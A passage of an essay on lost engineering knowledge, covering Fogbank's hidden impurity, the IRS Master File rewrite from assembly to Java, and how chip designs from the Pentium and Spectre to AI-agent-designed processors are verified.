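The original makers produced Fogbank for 14 years without knowing that they depended on the impurity, and during that first production run their ignorance apparently mattered little. The Navy trusted their product because it had worked in tests. The original scientists recorded some failed batches, but the process was dependable enough to supply the warheads as long as the ingredients and the cleaning method stayed the same.

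Nobody could have listed everything that had to stay the same, because nobody knew that making Fogbank depended on a certain amount of impurity in one ingredient. An engineer replacing an old cleaning method with a better one would have had no reason to consider the change a risk. Copying every detail of the old plant might have avoided the problem, but the plant was gone and modern safety rules prohibited an exact copy.

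NNSA noticed the fault before it built the bad material into warheads because the new batches failed to meet its standard for the finished material. The workers didn't need to know why a batch was bad to reject it, so their ignorance caused delay and expense but probably did not produce a defective weapon. An organization without a good test of the finished product could have made the same harmless-looking change and discovered the fault much later.

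It is harder to judge how much of the year's delay was due to ignorance. GAO blamed management, noting that the plant's late opening matched the warhead program's delay almost exactly. With another year of trial runs, engineers might have found the cause before the deadline. But NNSA needed that year because it had so much to relearn, along with some things that had not been known before.

Some people had used the Fogbank trouble to argue for designing new warheads. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which favors eventual disarmament, replies in *Curating the Stockpile* that existing programs were able to restore production once somebody gave it priority. That is fair for Fogbank, but the recovery relied on national laboratories, a surviving pilot plant and an agency that could absorb tens of millions of dollars in extra costs. The problem may also recur. The War Zone reports that in 2020 Allison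 Bawden of GAO reminded Congress of Fogbank when she testified that future weapons would need explosives, some of which NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993.

Finding the cause gave the new makers better control than the original makers had. The old process got the right amount of impurity by luck, so a new supplier or more thorough cleaning could have ruined the product. The new makers understand at least this part of the process, so they can predict what will happen if the impurity level falls and explain why. They can also change the cleaning method without spoiling the product, because they add the impurity themselves.

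### What outsiders cannot check

Secrecy limits how confident anyone can be in these conclusions. Arms Control Wonk quotes Dennis Ruddy, who ran Y-12 for the contractor, as saying, "The material is classified. Its composition is classified." The identity of the impurity is also secret, so independent chemists cannot repeat the investigation. GAO's auditors had access to classified information, so their dates and costs are fairly reliable, but their public report does not mention the impurity, and that part of the account comes from Los Alamos.

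The records don't mention that the impurity was essential, but that doesn't prove the original makers didn't know. A worker in 1980 might have noticed that the cleanest ingredients gave the worst batches and never written it down, in which case the knowledge existed and was later lost. The better evidence is that nobody controlled the effect. Managers who knew they needed the impurity would surely have ensured there was enough of it.

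The quality of the new Fogbank is also hard to judge from outside. In its August 2009 answers, NNSA stated four times that the new material is as good as the original, if not better. Its evidence is that the material meets its design requirements. Better process control makes the claim plausible, but meeting the requirements doesn't establish that the new material matches the original, and nobody can confirm that with a nuclear test.

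NNSA's public statements also need careful reading. In February 2009 it announced that the Navy had accepted the first refurbished W76 into the stockpile. Three months later a Navy spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the Navy had received none, and an engineer at Pantex said the warhead was still in pieces. NNSA replied that a federal council had accepted the final design, so the warhead was technically part of the stockpile. Some observers blamed Fogbank for this further delay, but *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP* (Lewis, 2009) concluded that it involved the system that arms and fires the warhead. NNSA acknowledged a minor fault in that system but denied that the fault had delayed delivery.

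## The US tax agency's Individual Master File

Fogbank's makers dispersed when the government closed their plant. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has kept its central tax program running for more than fifty years but has also lost many of the people who understood it. By September 2024, the agency had spent $2 billion on replacing the program, according to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025).

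The Individual Master File is the program that keeps the tax account of every individual filer. It posts returns and payments to the accounts, assesses tax and generates refunds. GAO's *Cost and Schedule Performance of Selected IRS Investments* (2021) notes that virtually all other IRS systems depend on its output, directly or indirectly. During the pandemic, the IRS also used the program to determine who was eligible for relief payments.

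### Tax law in assembly language

The IRS started using computers in the early 1960s. Sieger (2022), the agency's technology chief, recalls in *Modernizing tax processing systems* that planes carried tapes once a week from around the country to a computer center in Martinsburg, West Virginia, where 600 clerks punched 50 million cards a year. Official accounts give different dates for the Master File, ranging from 1963 to 1970.

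Programmers wrote most of the Master File in assembly language, in which each line usually stands for one instruction to the processor, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another line. Assembly programs are fast and need little memory, which was expensive at the time. When the government paid a tax rebate in 1975, the IRS used six computers with 512 kilobytes of memory each and a seventh with two megabytes, according to a column by Federal News Network. But assembly is much harder to write and maintain than other languages, and it may run only on the type of computer it was written for. Terry Milholland, a former IRS technology chief, still considered the Master File's code well written and "incredibly efficient and effective."

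Congress kept changing the tax law, and programmers added the changes to the existing code. *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Making Progress* (2020), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, put the Master File at about 961,000 lines of code. Most of the tax logic is in two programs, runs 12 and 15, which together have about 146,000 active lines. Sieger counted over 6,000 logical paths that a replacement would have to account for, some of which the IRS uses only once every ten years.

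Anyone can look up what Congress required, but it is harder to find out how a programmer in 1975 turned a law into instructions, and why they did it that way. When the IRS set out to replace runs 12 and 15, it had to assign people to "logic harvesting," which means working out the rules from the code.

An invented example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a programmer in 1971 adds three instructions:

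```
      TM   ACCT+41,X'08'
      BZ   NEXT
      SP   TAXDUE,=P'20'
NEXT  ...
```

In three assembly instructions, TM tests a bit in the taxpayer's record, BZ skips ahead if the bit is 0, and SP subtracts $20 from the tax. Anyone who knows assembly can see what the instructions do, but not which taxpayers the credit is meant for. In 1971 the bit marks people over 65, who get a $20 credit for that year only. In 1978 Congress gives flood victims a $20 credit, and a second programmer reuses the bit to save memory, because the old credit has expired. In 1985 Congress raises the flood credit to $30, so a third programmer changes the 20 to 30. New flood victims now get the right amount, but an older taxpayer whose 1971 return is still in dispute gets $10 too much.

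Some assembly programs change their own instructions as they run, so the written code does not show what the processor will do. The IRS built a tool to analyze the Master File, and it counted this kind of code, among other things.

### The people who could read it

The IRS could work safely with such code as long as it employed people who remembered what the bit meant. In 2018, GAO reported that 24 Master File developers had retired or moved to other jobs between 2011 and 2017. That left 32 for the 2017 filing season, about four fewer than the work required. Training a new developer took four to five years, because developers had to know how the agency processes taxes as well as how to write the code. The IRS had traditionally recruited them from its own staff, but after budget cuts it could no longer pay travel and moving costs.

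Another old system, the Integrated Data Retrieval System, was in a worse position. IRS employees use it to look up and update taxpayers' records. It had lost 30 developers in five years and was 20 short. Ten of its functions each had only one person available to support them. If one of those people left, there could be nobody who understood that function, at least until a colleague learned it.

The shortage also slowed the replacement, because the IRS needed the same few experts to update the old program every year and to explain it to the people rewriting it. The IRS paused 7 of the replacement's 15 projects, partly because it had too few people who knew both assembly and tax processing, and partly because it had too few programmers for the new language.

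Even so, the old program kept working. It met all of its performance targets in fiscal 2016 and the first half of fiscal 2017, including one for errors in refunds, and GAO found that no errors crashed it in fiscal 2019 or 2020. The IRS set these targets itself, so meeting them shows that the program was dependable by the agency's standards, not that every tax bill was right. Its most public failure came in April 2018, when electronic filing went down for several hours just before the deadline. The IRS extended the deadline, and FedScoop attributed the outage to problems with the Master File. But faulty equipment can also cause an outage, so this one is poor evidence about whether the code applied the tax law correctly.

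### The automatic translator

The IRS began the current replacement program in 2009 and planned to replace selected functions of the Master File by 2014. That year, it instead started work on a tool to translate the assembly code into Java, a modern language that many programmers know.

A team of about eight people, led by the engineer Jian Wang, built the translator. The translator separated the data from the instructions, traced how the program moved from one instruction to the next, and looked for familiar patterns. It expressed these in an intermediate "technical rule language" and generated Java from that. It then compared the results of the old and new code byte by byte. Wang told Federal News Network that in tests on production-sized data, the Java had accurately reproduced what the assembly did.

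Three assessments nevertheless went against using the Java code. In 2015, the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the government, found that the translator would not perform well enough to meet the schedule. It also found that the Java did not adequately capture the tax rules and copied the old program's structure, which made it needlessly complex and impossible to maintain. The agency's review in 2016 found the Java more complex than the original assembly code. IRS programmers would still have had to learn how the old mainframe worked, though avoiding this was a main reason for the conversion. In 2017, the consulting firm Deloitte recommended using the translated code only as an aid to writing a new program, and the IRS agreed that September.

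The Federal News Network column presents this as a lost opportunity. Wang's special employment terms had run out that summer, and by the time the government approved a permanent post, he had accepted another job. His departure can't have helped, but two of the three assessments were already critical before he left. Wang and the reviewers could both have been right, because a translation can give the correct output and still be unreadable. In the invented example, a perfect translator would produce Java that tests the same bit and subtracts the same amount, but its readers still wouldn't know about the retirees.

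### Rewriting by scenario

The IRS then had teams rewrite runs 12 and 15 by hand, starting from scenarios such as assessing a tax, receiving a payment or adjusting an account. For each scenario, the teams worked out which pieces of the old program it used, then designed, wrote and tested replacements. They used the translator's Java as one of their sources. TIGTA's auditors looked for other organizations that had converted assembly to Java and found one company, which had converted 10,000 lines.

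The IRS expected to convert about 214,000 lines of code in all. By October 2021 it had converted 168,454, according to TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project’s Estimation Methodology Aligns with Best Practices* (2022). The planned end of development had slipped from August 2021 to April 2023. The 2017 tax law alone delayed the work by five months, because it required widespread changes to the old code that then had to be made in the new code.

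People who have worked through every scenario should understand the resulting program better than they would a translator's output. But an independent contractor warned in 2020 that the tax rules would be nearly as hard to trace and change in the new program as in the old one, because programmers were again embedding them in the code. The contractor recommended keeping the rules separate from the code, in a form that people who don't program in Java could read. The IRS continued an experiment with this approach and began documenting the rules. Its risk register listed the risk that, without enough documentation, the IRS would not be ready to make the annual changes to the new program or handle faults in it. The IRS could therefore have modernized the program and still had much the same cognitive debt.

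### The parallel run

The IRS checked the new program by running both versions on the same data and comparing the results, which had to match. Testers sorted the differences into three groups. The first group were mistakes in the Java code. The second came from faulty logic or data in the old Master File, though some of these were only harmless formatting inconsistencies. The IRS left the third group alone as "acceptable differences" after testing that they did not disrupt other systems.

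The IRS also planned to run the new program on live work alongside the old one. Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* quotes Danny Werfel, then head of the agency, as saying the aim was to make sure both were "generating identical outcomes."

The new program was supposed to complete 38 processing cycles without a defect before the parallel run began. By September 2023 the project's managers knew that it would not. In November the technology chief approved starting the parallel run in April 2024 anyway, while programmers went on fixing defects. Staff then closed the entry for this problem in the agency's risk register, which also removed it from the quarterly reports that Congress relied on. TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024) objected that the risk remained.

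Another weakness of the plan was that the new program would handle real refunds in its first peak filing season. The parallel run would last from April to December 2024, and the IRS would switch to the new program in January 2025. An internal briefing listed this timing among seven concerns, along with incomplete testing of the year-end cycles and the need to keep the old program ready as a fallback.

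In the fall of 2024 Werfel postponed the switch until after the 2025 filing season. He told Nextgov/FCW that a failed launch would have drawn staff away from the agency's other modernization projects. The inspector general had reported that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million (Government Executive, *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million*, 2024). But the delay gave the IRS a chance to compare the two programs during a peak season, which was probably valuable because a failed launch could have held up tens of millions of refunds.

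### What a clean comparison would show

If the IRS runs a million randomly chosen returns through both programs and finds no mismatch, it can be 95 percent confident, by the 3/n rule, that fewer than about 3 returns per million would differ. In a season with 150 million returns, that still allows up to about 450 mismatches. If the IRS compared all 150 million and found no mismatch, the same rule would allow up to about three in another season like it.

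Rare rules are a bigger problem than these averages suggest. If a rule applies to one return in ten million, about 15 people use it each year, but a random sample of a million returns has less than a 10 percent chance of including any of their returns. A path the IRS uses once every ten years may not come up even in a full season's parallel run.

Programmers can test such paths with made-up cases, but only if somebody knows the path exists or a tool shows that no test has run it. In early 2020 the project's tests of individual pieces of code ran only about 45 percent of the new program, and by May 2021 they had reached the goal of 80 percent. The developers had asked to use real taxpayer data in these tests, but the IRS refused because the testing software did not protect the data well enough.

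A comparison on past returns also can't show how the new program will handle a tax law that Congress hasn't passed yet. Programmers have to understand the program well enough to change it when a new law passes.

### The 2026 filing season

The IRS has used Java versions of runs 12 and 15 in production since mid-2025, according to its *Capital Investment Plan*. It has also put Java versions of runs 6 to 11, which prepare transactions for posting, into production, and it plans to finish moving runs 2 to 11 off assembly. It has not started converting the runs that finalize accounts.

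The switch came in a turbulent year for the agency. Its technology department lost 450 employees in February 2025, and in March the IRS put 48 senior technology staff on leave. More than half of them were key managers or people hired for their expertise in restructuring, according to TIGTA's *Progress of Information Technology Modernization Efforts for Calendar Year 2024* (2025). That month the IRS also paused its modernization programs to reconsider its priorities. It had planned to finish replacing the Master File in fiscal 2028.

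Congress then passed a large tax law in July 2025. About 45 percent of the individual returns filed in the 2026 season claimed at least one of its benefits, according to the IRS (2026). A parallel run completed before the law passed could not have tested these provisions, so the season tested whether the remaining staff could change the system correctly. MeriTalk's *IRS staff exodus threatens severe risks GAO says* describes a warning in an internal report that critical technology would not be ready when the season opened.

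Cohn (2026), in *IRS had successful filing season despite challenges*, calls the season largely successful, though millions of people waited a long time for refunds. The inspector general had also judged the 2025 season successful, according to Accounting Today's *TIGTA worried about tax season amid IRS staff cuts*. The delays may have had more to do with staffing and new procedures than with the Java code. But a successful season is only weak evidence that the code calculates every tax correctly, because a taxpayer who gets a slightly wrong refund may never notice.

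### Can AI recover the reasons?

Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, reports that the IRS has already used AI-assisted tools to improve its new Java code, and that its chief wants an "AI-first IRS" after the agency cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025. AI is much better at working with old code than the 2014 translator was, but it is unclear whether it can also recover the understanding lost when the developers left.

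Video games provide some of the best evidence. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (2026) reports that by October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild commercial games' source code from the finished programs, work that used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the task suits AI agents because they can check their results automatically against the original.

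In the strictest version of this work, the rebuilt source must compile into the same bytes as the original game. A match is stronger evidence than any parallel run, because identical programs on the same machine will behave the same way on every input, including ones nobody has tried. The IRS can't use this check, since a Java program will never have the same bytes as an assembly program. It can only compare what the two programs do on the returns it has.

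Neither check tests whether an explanation of the code is right. Suppose an AI system rewrites the code for the $20 credit and names the bit "flood victim." The new code would match the old code just as well if the system had named it "over 65" or "bit 41." A plausible but wrong name could do more harm than no name, because the next programmer might trust it.

To test an explanation of the code, someone has to compare it with something else. The IRS is better placed to do this than Fogbank's makers were, because the tax laws are public and the agency's old forms and instructions show how it applied them. An AI system could search these documents for a $20 credit, find both the 1971 and the 1978 provisions, and suggest that the bit once had two meanings. A tax specialist could then check the suggestion against the statutes. This might recover much of the code's purpose, but not a programmer's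 unrecorded reason for an odd choice.

Somebody at the agency also has to learn what the AI system finds. Naur thought that a program's theory exists in people's heads. A team that spends years rebuilding a program by hand acquires much of that theory, but AI can produce the code without anyone learning how it works. In October 2026 decomp.dev, a website for hobbyists who rebuild games, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

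### Copying old mistakes

A game hobbyist usually wants the original game, including its bugs, whereas a tax agency wants to apply the law, which its old program may have applied wrongly. If the Master File has overcharged a few widows since 1983 and the new program overcharges them by the same amount, comparing the two programs won't reveal the error. If a programmer reads the law and writes the rule correctly, the comparison will show a mismatch. For a programmer under pressure to reduce mismatches, the easiest way to remove this one is to copy the old program's mistake.

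Comparing the new program with the old one can therefore reveal old mistakes only where the new program does not simply imitate the old one. This favors rewriting from scenarios over automatic translation, since people who start from the tax rules are more likely to produce a mismatch worth investigating. The IRS found faulty logic or data in the Master File this way. The inspector general's 2024 audit does not give the number of cases in which a taxpayer had paid the wrong amount.

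Correcting a mistake in the Master File is also risky. Hundreds of other IRS systems use its data, and their programmers may have adjusted some of them long ago to compensate for the mistake without recording why. Correcting it could then break a system that had worked for decades, much as cleaner ingredients spoiled Fogbank.

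## Chips designed by software, by search and by AI

The IRS rejected its automatic translator partly because people would have had to maintain the Java it produced. Chip designers also depend on automatic translation, but they rarely edit its output. To change a design, they edit the description they wrote and rerun the tools.

Even so, a complex chip such as a graphics processor can need nearly a thousand engineers, according to NYU's *Chips for the Rest of Us*. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of a new leading-edge design at well over $400 million and the time at 18 to 36 months. Sending a finished layout to the factory can cost tens of millions of dollars, so a team cannot afford to wait until then to find its mistakes. Checking the design beforehand, called verification, takes more than half of the design budget by common estimates.

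### From description to layout

Engineers first decide which instructions a processor will carry out and how to divide it into units. They then write down the behavior of each unit in a hardware description language such as Verilog. A line for a burglar alarm might look like this:

```
assign alarm = armed & (door | window);
```

An engineer might write a line specifying that an alarm sounds if it is armed and the door or the window is open. A synthesis program translates the line into logic gates, tiny circuits that each compute a simple function such as AND or OR. It may use a different arrangement from the engineer's, such as "armed and door, or armed and window," if that suits the available gates better. Another program places the gates and routes the wires between them. Others estimate the chip's power use and check that signals arrive on time.

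After such a step, an equivalence checker can prove that the new version behaves like the old one. The alarm has three inputs, so the checker has only eight cases to compare. For larger circuits, it works with formulas instead of listing cases. The industry uses such checks widely, as the Intel engineer John O'Leary reported in *Chips with Confidence* (2016).

Nobody inspects the final layout gate by gate. The Pentium of 1993 had 3.1 million transistors, and today's processors have billions. Engineers understand the description instead, and they keep it understandable by following strict rules. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) summarizes the strategy as breaking the system into parts that people can understand individually, restricting how the parts interact, and repeating this at each level. For example, most digital chips have a clock so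 that each unit passes on its results at set times, and neighboring units can ignore what its voltages do in between.

A design team can therefore have nearly full coverage of a chip without reading its layout. The team can predict the chip's behavior by simulation, explain it from the description, and change it by editing the description. But an equivalence check only compares one version of a design with another. If an engineer forgot to specify that the alarm should also sound when someone breaks the garage lock, every later version will have the same omission, and every equivalence check will pass.

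### The Pentium division bug

In October 1994, a number theorist named Nicely noticed that three Pentium computers gave the wrong answer for 1/824633702441, while his older machines got it right. Intel had already found the problem in its own tests that May, but at first it offered new chips only to customers who could show they needed the accuracy. After IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, Intel agreed to replace everyone's chips, at a cost of $475 million.

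For *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Ken Shirriff examined the Pentium's transistors under a microscope to find the cause of its division error. The chip used a fast method of division that estimates each digit of the answer and corrects the estimate with the next digit. To divide 87 by 3 this way, a person could guess 3 for the tens, see that 90 is 3 too much, and write −1 for the units, which gives 30 − 1, or 29. The Pentium worked in base 4 and looked up each digit in a table with 2,048 cells. The method can correct small errors in a digit but not large ones. Sixteen cells that should have contained a 2 contained a 0. Eleven of them made no difference, but the other five could cause wrong answers.

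About one random division in nine billion used one of the five cells. By the 3/n rule, a tester would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one error. Checking the table directly would have been far easier, because a short program could have compared all 2,048 cells with the correct formula.

Shirriff thinks Intel chose the wrong formula. To save time, the chip used an adder that postpones carrying, which could make a lookup land one cell too low, so the boundaries in the table had to allow for that. Shirriff found that the missing cells are exactly where they would be if someone had shifted a boundary that should have stayed put. Published papers on the method discussed this interaction between adder and table, so the error was a mistake by someone at Intel rather than a gap in the field's understanding.

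Intel instead said that a script had left out a few entries while copying the table into the chip. If so, comparing the chip's table with the intended table would have exposed the error. If Shirriff is right, the intended table was itself wrong, and the checkers would have needed to compare it with the mathematics of division. Shirriff has the better evidence, since the missing entries follow a mathematical boundary, which a copying error would be unlikely to do.

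Intel calculated that a typical user would encounter an error from the bug once in 27,000 years, whereas IBM thought it could happen every few days. The estimates differed because the failure rate depends on which numbers people divide. Shirriff mostly sides with Intel, since Nicely seems to have been the only person to notice the bug in actual use.

Intel had funded academic research on proving circuits correct since 1990, and formed its own research group early in 1995. By 1998 it had checked the Pentium Pro's entire floating-point unit, which handles fractions and very large numbers, against a mathematical specification. O'Leary reported that by 2016 Intel was using proofs on virtually all the arithmetic circuits in its processors and graphics chips.

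Such a proof starts by simulating the circuit with symbols in place of ones and zeros. If the inputs to a one-bit adder are p and q, the carry is "p and q" and the sum is "p or q, but not both." A program then compares these formulas with the specification, and this one comparison covers every possible input. For a multiplier, engineers verify the stages separately, and a theorem prover checks that the stages together perform ordinary multiplication. The proof is needed because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of 64-bit numbers, too many to test.

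O'Leary called clear specifications "more valuable than gold," because without them there is nothing to prove. Arithmetic has clear specifications because mathematicians settled long ago what multiplication means. For most other chip functions, designers describe what they want in English, tables and diagrams. A proof about one block also needs an accurate model of the blocks around it, and O'Leary said the effort of writing these models limited the use of proofs.

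### Spectre

A specification can also be clear but still omit something important. Fetching a value from memory may take a processor several hundred clock cycles. In a technique called speculative execution, a fast processor predicts which way the program will go and continues instead of waiting. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results. Designers had assumed that the discarded work was harmless.

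*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed how to steal secrets by exploiting a processor's predictions. Suppose a program checks that a requested position is inside a list before reading it. An attacker makes many valid requests, so the processor starts to predict that requests will be valid. The attacker then requests a position far outside the list, where the program keeps a password. While the check is still waiting for data, the processor reads one byte of the password, say 83, and uses it to fetch slot 83 of a second list.

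The check then fails, and the processor discards both results. But slot 83 stays in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 possible slots and finds that slot 83 is the fastest. That reveals the byte, and the attacker can repeat the trick for the rest of the password.

Kocher and colleagues carried out such attacks on processors from Intel, AMD, Samsung and Qualcomm. The processors were working as specified. An instruction set's specification describes how each instruction changes the registers and memory, but not how long the instruction takes or what it leaves in the cache.

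*Spectre is here to stay*, by Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues at Google (2019), argues that the flaws were part of the basic design of processors, rather than bugs in particular chips, and that even a processor proved correct could have them. For every state that the specification describes, a processor has many internal states. Its registers and memory can be the same whether or not slot 83 is in the cache, so a proof of correctness allows both states. But the running times differ, so anyone with a clock can tell the two states apart.

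Researchers had known for years that caches leak information through timing, and speculative execution was a standard technique, but for decades experts overlooked the danger of combining the two. The flaw arose from the interaction between these parts and was present in essentially every high-performance processor, regardless of manufacturer. Comparing the chips' outputs with the specification would never have revealed it, because no output was wrong.

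Mcilroy and colleagues knew of no comprehensive remedy in software, and Google changed its Chrome browser to rely on separate processes to protect data. Kocher and colleagues wanted instruction-set specifications to define what a processor may leak. The attacks also multiplied, and *Penetrating Shields* (2023) cites many variants.

### A circuit that nobody designed

Circuit designers ordinarily restrict how a circuit's parts interact so that they can follow what it does. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted to see what a circuit could do without those restrictions. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose cells and connections can be set by software, and had a program search for a circuit by trial and error.

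The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson allowed only 100 cells and no clock. A signal passes through a cell in a few billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes a ten-thousandth of a second to repeat. Many people thought no such circuit could work.

The program began with 50 random settings of the cells, each 1,800 bits long. It loaded each into the real chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored how much the average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. It then bred the next 50 from the current ones, favoring those with high scores and changing a few bits at random. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project.

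Thompson then held the outputs of cells at constant values to find out which cells mattered. Doing this to most of the cells had no effect, which left 32 that contributed. Some of these had no wired path to the circuit's output, yet holding one of them constant made the circuit much worse. An engineer who tidied up the design by removing unconnected cells would therefore have ruined it. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

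The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. During the search, the chip's temperature stayed within about 5°C of 31°C, and in that range the circuit worked perfectly. Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, and each time the output became unsteady for one of the tones. When he moved the circuit to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, though 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He expected similar trouble on another chip of the same model, because delays differ slightly from chip to chip.

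Thompson had learned which cells mattered and where the circuit stopped working, but this did not explain how it worked. In a magazine article reposted in 2007, Clive Davidson described a circuit of Thompson's that distinguished the spoken words "go" and "stop," and wrote that Thompson did not know how it worked.

Thompson's plan for making such circuits dependable did not require explaining how they worked. He proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages, to select for circuits that work under a wider range of conditions. He acknowledged that the plan might not succeed, because no series of trials could include every combination of conditions.

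### Radio chips that look random

Engineers have since put unexplained shapes into practical chips. A radio chip contains metal structures that guide and combine high-frequency signals. Designers usually create these structures by adjusting a familiar template, as *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* explains. In inverse design, they instead specify the behavior they want, and a computer searches for a shape that produces it.

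In December 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton published a deep-learning method for designing structures for wireless chips in *Nature Communications*. It produces a complex structure in minutes, where conventional algorithms may take weeks. When connected to circuits, the structures can do things engineers could not achieve before, such as work over a much wider range of frequencies. Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* quotes Sengupta: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." In August 2025, the operator of the US National Semiconductor Technology Center announced a grant of nearly $10 million for a project led by Sengupta to automate radio chip design, according to Princeton University (2025).

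*This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes how Vinay Chenna, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, and his professor, Hossein Hashemi, get similar results without machine learning. Their algorithm divides up to seven layers of metal into tiny pixels and starts from a simple shape such as a spiral. It adds or removes metal at a random pixel, simulates the whole circuit, and keeps the change if performance improves. One component has about 10³²⁴ possible layouts. Chenna estimates that generating enough examples to train a neural network would take decades.

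Tower Semiconductor manufactured the chips with its standard process. Chenna's power amplifiers converted more than 30 percent of the power they drew into signal at car radar frequencies, on chips smaller than a grain of rice. Chenna says he and Hashemi cannot explain why the shapes work. Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, says he cannot explain why the computer's designs are better than his own.

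The designers still understand more about these chips than Thompson did about his circuit. The physics of metal and electromagnetic waves is well known, so a simulator can predict what a shape will do before anyone makes it. Thompson could only load a circuit into the chip and watch. Chenna and Hashemi lack an explanation that an engineer could reuse, such as "this loop cancels that reflection." Without one, they probably cannot adapt a shape to a new frequency by hand, but they can run the search again.

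It also helps that the opaque part is small and has a narrow job. An amplifier receives signals in a known frequency band, and engineers can measure its output across that band. A strange shape doesn't always have to be manufactured exactly right to work. The FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* reports that another group's inverse-designed devices kept performing well despite small variations in manufacturing.

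### Processors designed by AI agents

A processor has a much wider job than an amplifier because it must run any program it is given. In 2023, a group led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences used AI to design a simple processor in five hours. The group then had the chip manufactured and used it in a computer that could run Linux. Halfacree reports in *Researchers Build an AI for Chip Design* that it was about as fast as an Intel 486, a chip from some 30 years earlier.

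In March 2026, the company Verkor described VerCore, a processor that its AI agent took from a written request to a finished layout in 12 hours. The 219-word request specified a design that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set, and works on each instruction in five stages. It also set a target speed of 1.6 GHz and a limit of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction on average. The resulting processor would run at 1.48 GHz and perform roughly like a laptop processor from 2011.

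The agent checked its work largely by differential testing, which means giving the same input to several systems that should agree. It ran programs on a simulation of VerCore and on Spike, an established simulator of RISC-V processors, and investigated every disagreement. In one test, VerCore jumped to the right place in a program but still carried out an instruction it should have skipped, so the third value it stored was wrong. The agent traced the error to the circuit that cancels such instructions and set out to repair it.

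The agent also had some mistaken ideas about hardware. It once reasoned that fewer lines of dependent code would make the circuit faster, as if Verilog were ordinary software. Reports from the conventional timing tools corrected this. Verkor also had to write its request carefully. When it left out the limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a design that worked but ran certain programs much more slowly.

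Matching Spike on a set of test programs is good evidence that VerCore runs ordinary code correctly, but it would be weak evidence against a fault like the Pentium's, because VerCore's multiplier takes pairs of 32-bit numbers and there are about 18 billion billion such pairs. Krishna and colleagues describe tests and reviews by the agent, not a mathematical proof. Engineers do know how to prove such a circuit correct, though, since it is of the same well-known type that O'Leary used to explain Intel's proofs.

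People wrote the request, supplied the reference material and decided when to stop the agent. Verkor had not manufactured the chip. It estimated that a production-ready version would still need a team of five to ten experts, according to a daily.dev summary of IEEE Spectrum's report.

Later in 2026, other groups moved from simulation to FPGAs, real hardware that can run far more test cases in the same time. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), AI agents extended a basic processor and measured each version's performance on an FPGA. A person set the goal for each stage, suggested techniques such as running instructions out of order, approved the work and decided when to stop. The agents wrote and checked the hardware code. The coordinating model gave each worker agent a written hypothesis and the conditions its change had to meet, which left a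 record of why the agents tried each change.

In August, the startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, a chip for running AI models. Two people wrote its specification, and the company's AI system designed and verified the chip in under two weeks. A small version, Redwood Nano, runs AI models on an FPGA. In *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, the analyst Jon Peddie (2026) called the project "a prototype and a projection" because the full chip did not yet exist.

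Architect Labs gave its AI more freedom with Frostbite, a general-purpose processor announced in November. *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the system developed everything from the compiler and instruction set to the final layout, considering 58 design ideas and keeping 37. It built the processor around interaction nets, a mathematical model of computation from 1990 in which every step is local and every value has exactly one owner.

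People still decided what Frostbite should be good at. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) explains that they chose 25 test programs and let the agents tune the design on ten of them. In tests before manufacture, Frostbite delivered 4.59 times as much performance per watt as a conventional core. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that the figure was 3.83 times on the 15 programs that the agents had not used for tuning. That lower figure better indicates how Frostbite would perform on other programs.

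Speed is easier to establish than correctness for such a design. VerCore's agent could check its processor against Spike, a RISC-V simulator, because other people had already defined RISC-V and built the simulator. A new instruction set has no independent simulator. If the same AI system writes both the processor and the model used to check it, the same misunderstanding could appear in both, and the comparison would miss it. Having a different team write the model from the specification would reduce this risk, if people can understand the specification.

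Established suppliers of design software are building the older checks into their AI products. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes seven specialized agents that Synopsys planned to make generally available by the end of 2026. Siemens (2026) says that conventional, deterministic tools check its agents' work at every step. Such tools will catch an agent that breaks a circuit while making it smaller. They are less useful if the agent has misunderstood what the customer wanted, so people still have to review the specification and the choice of tests.

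## Compilers and the machine code nobody reads

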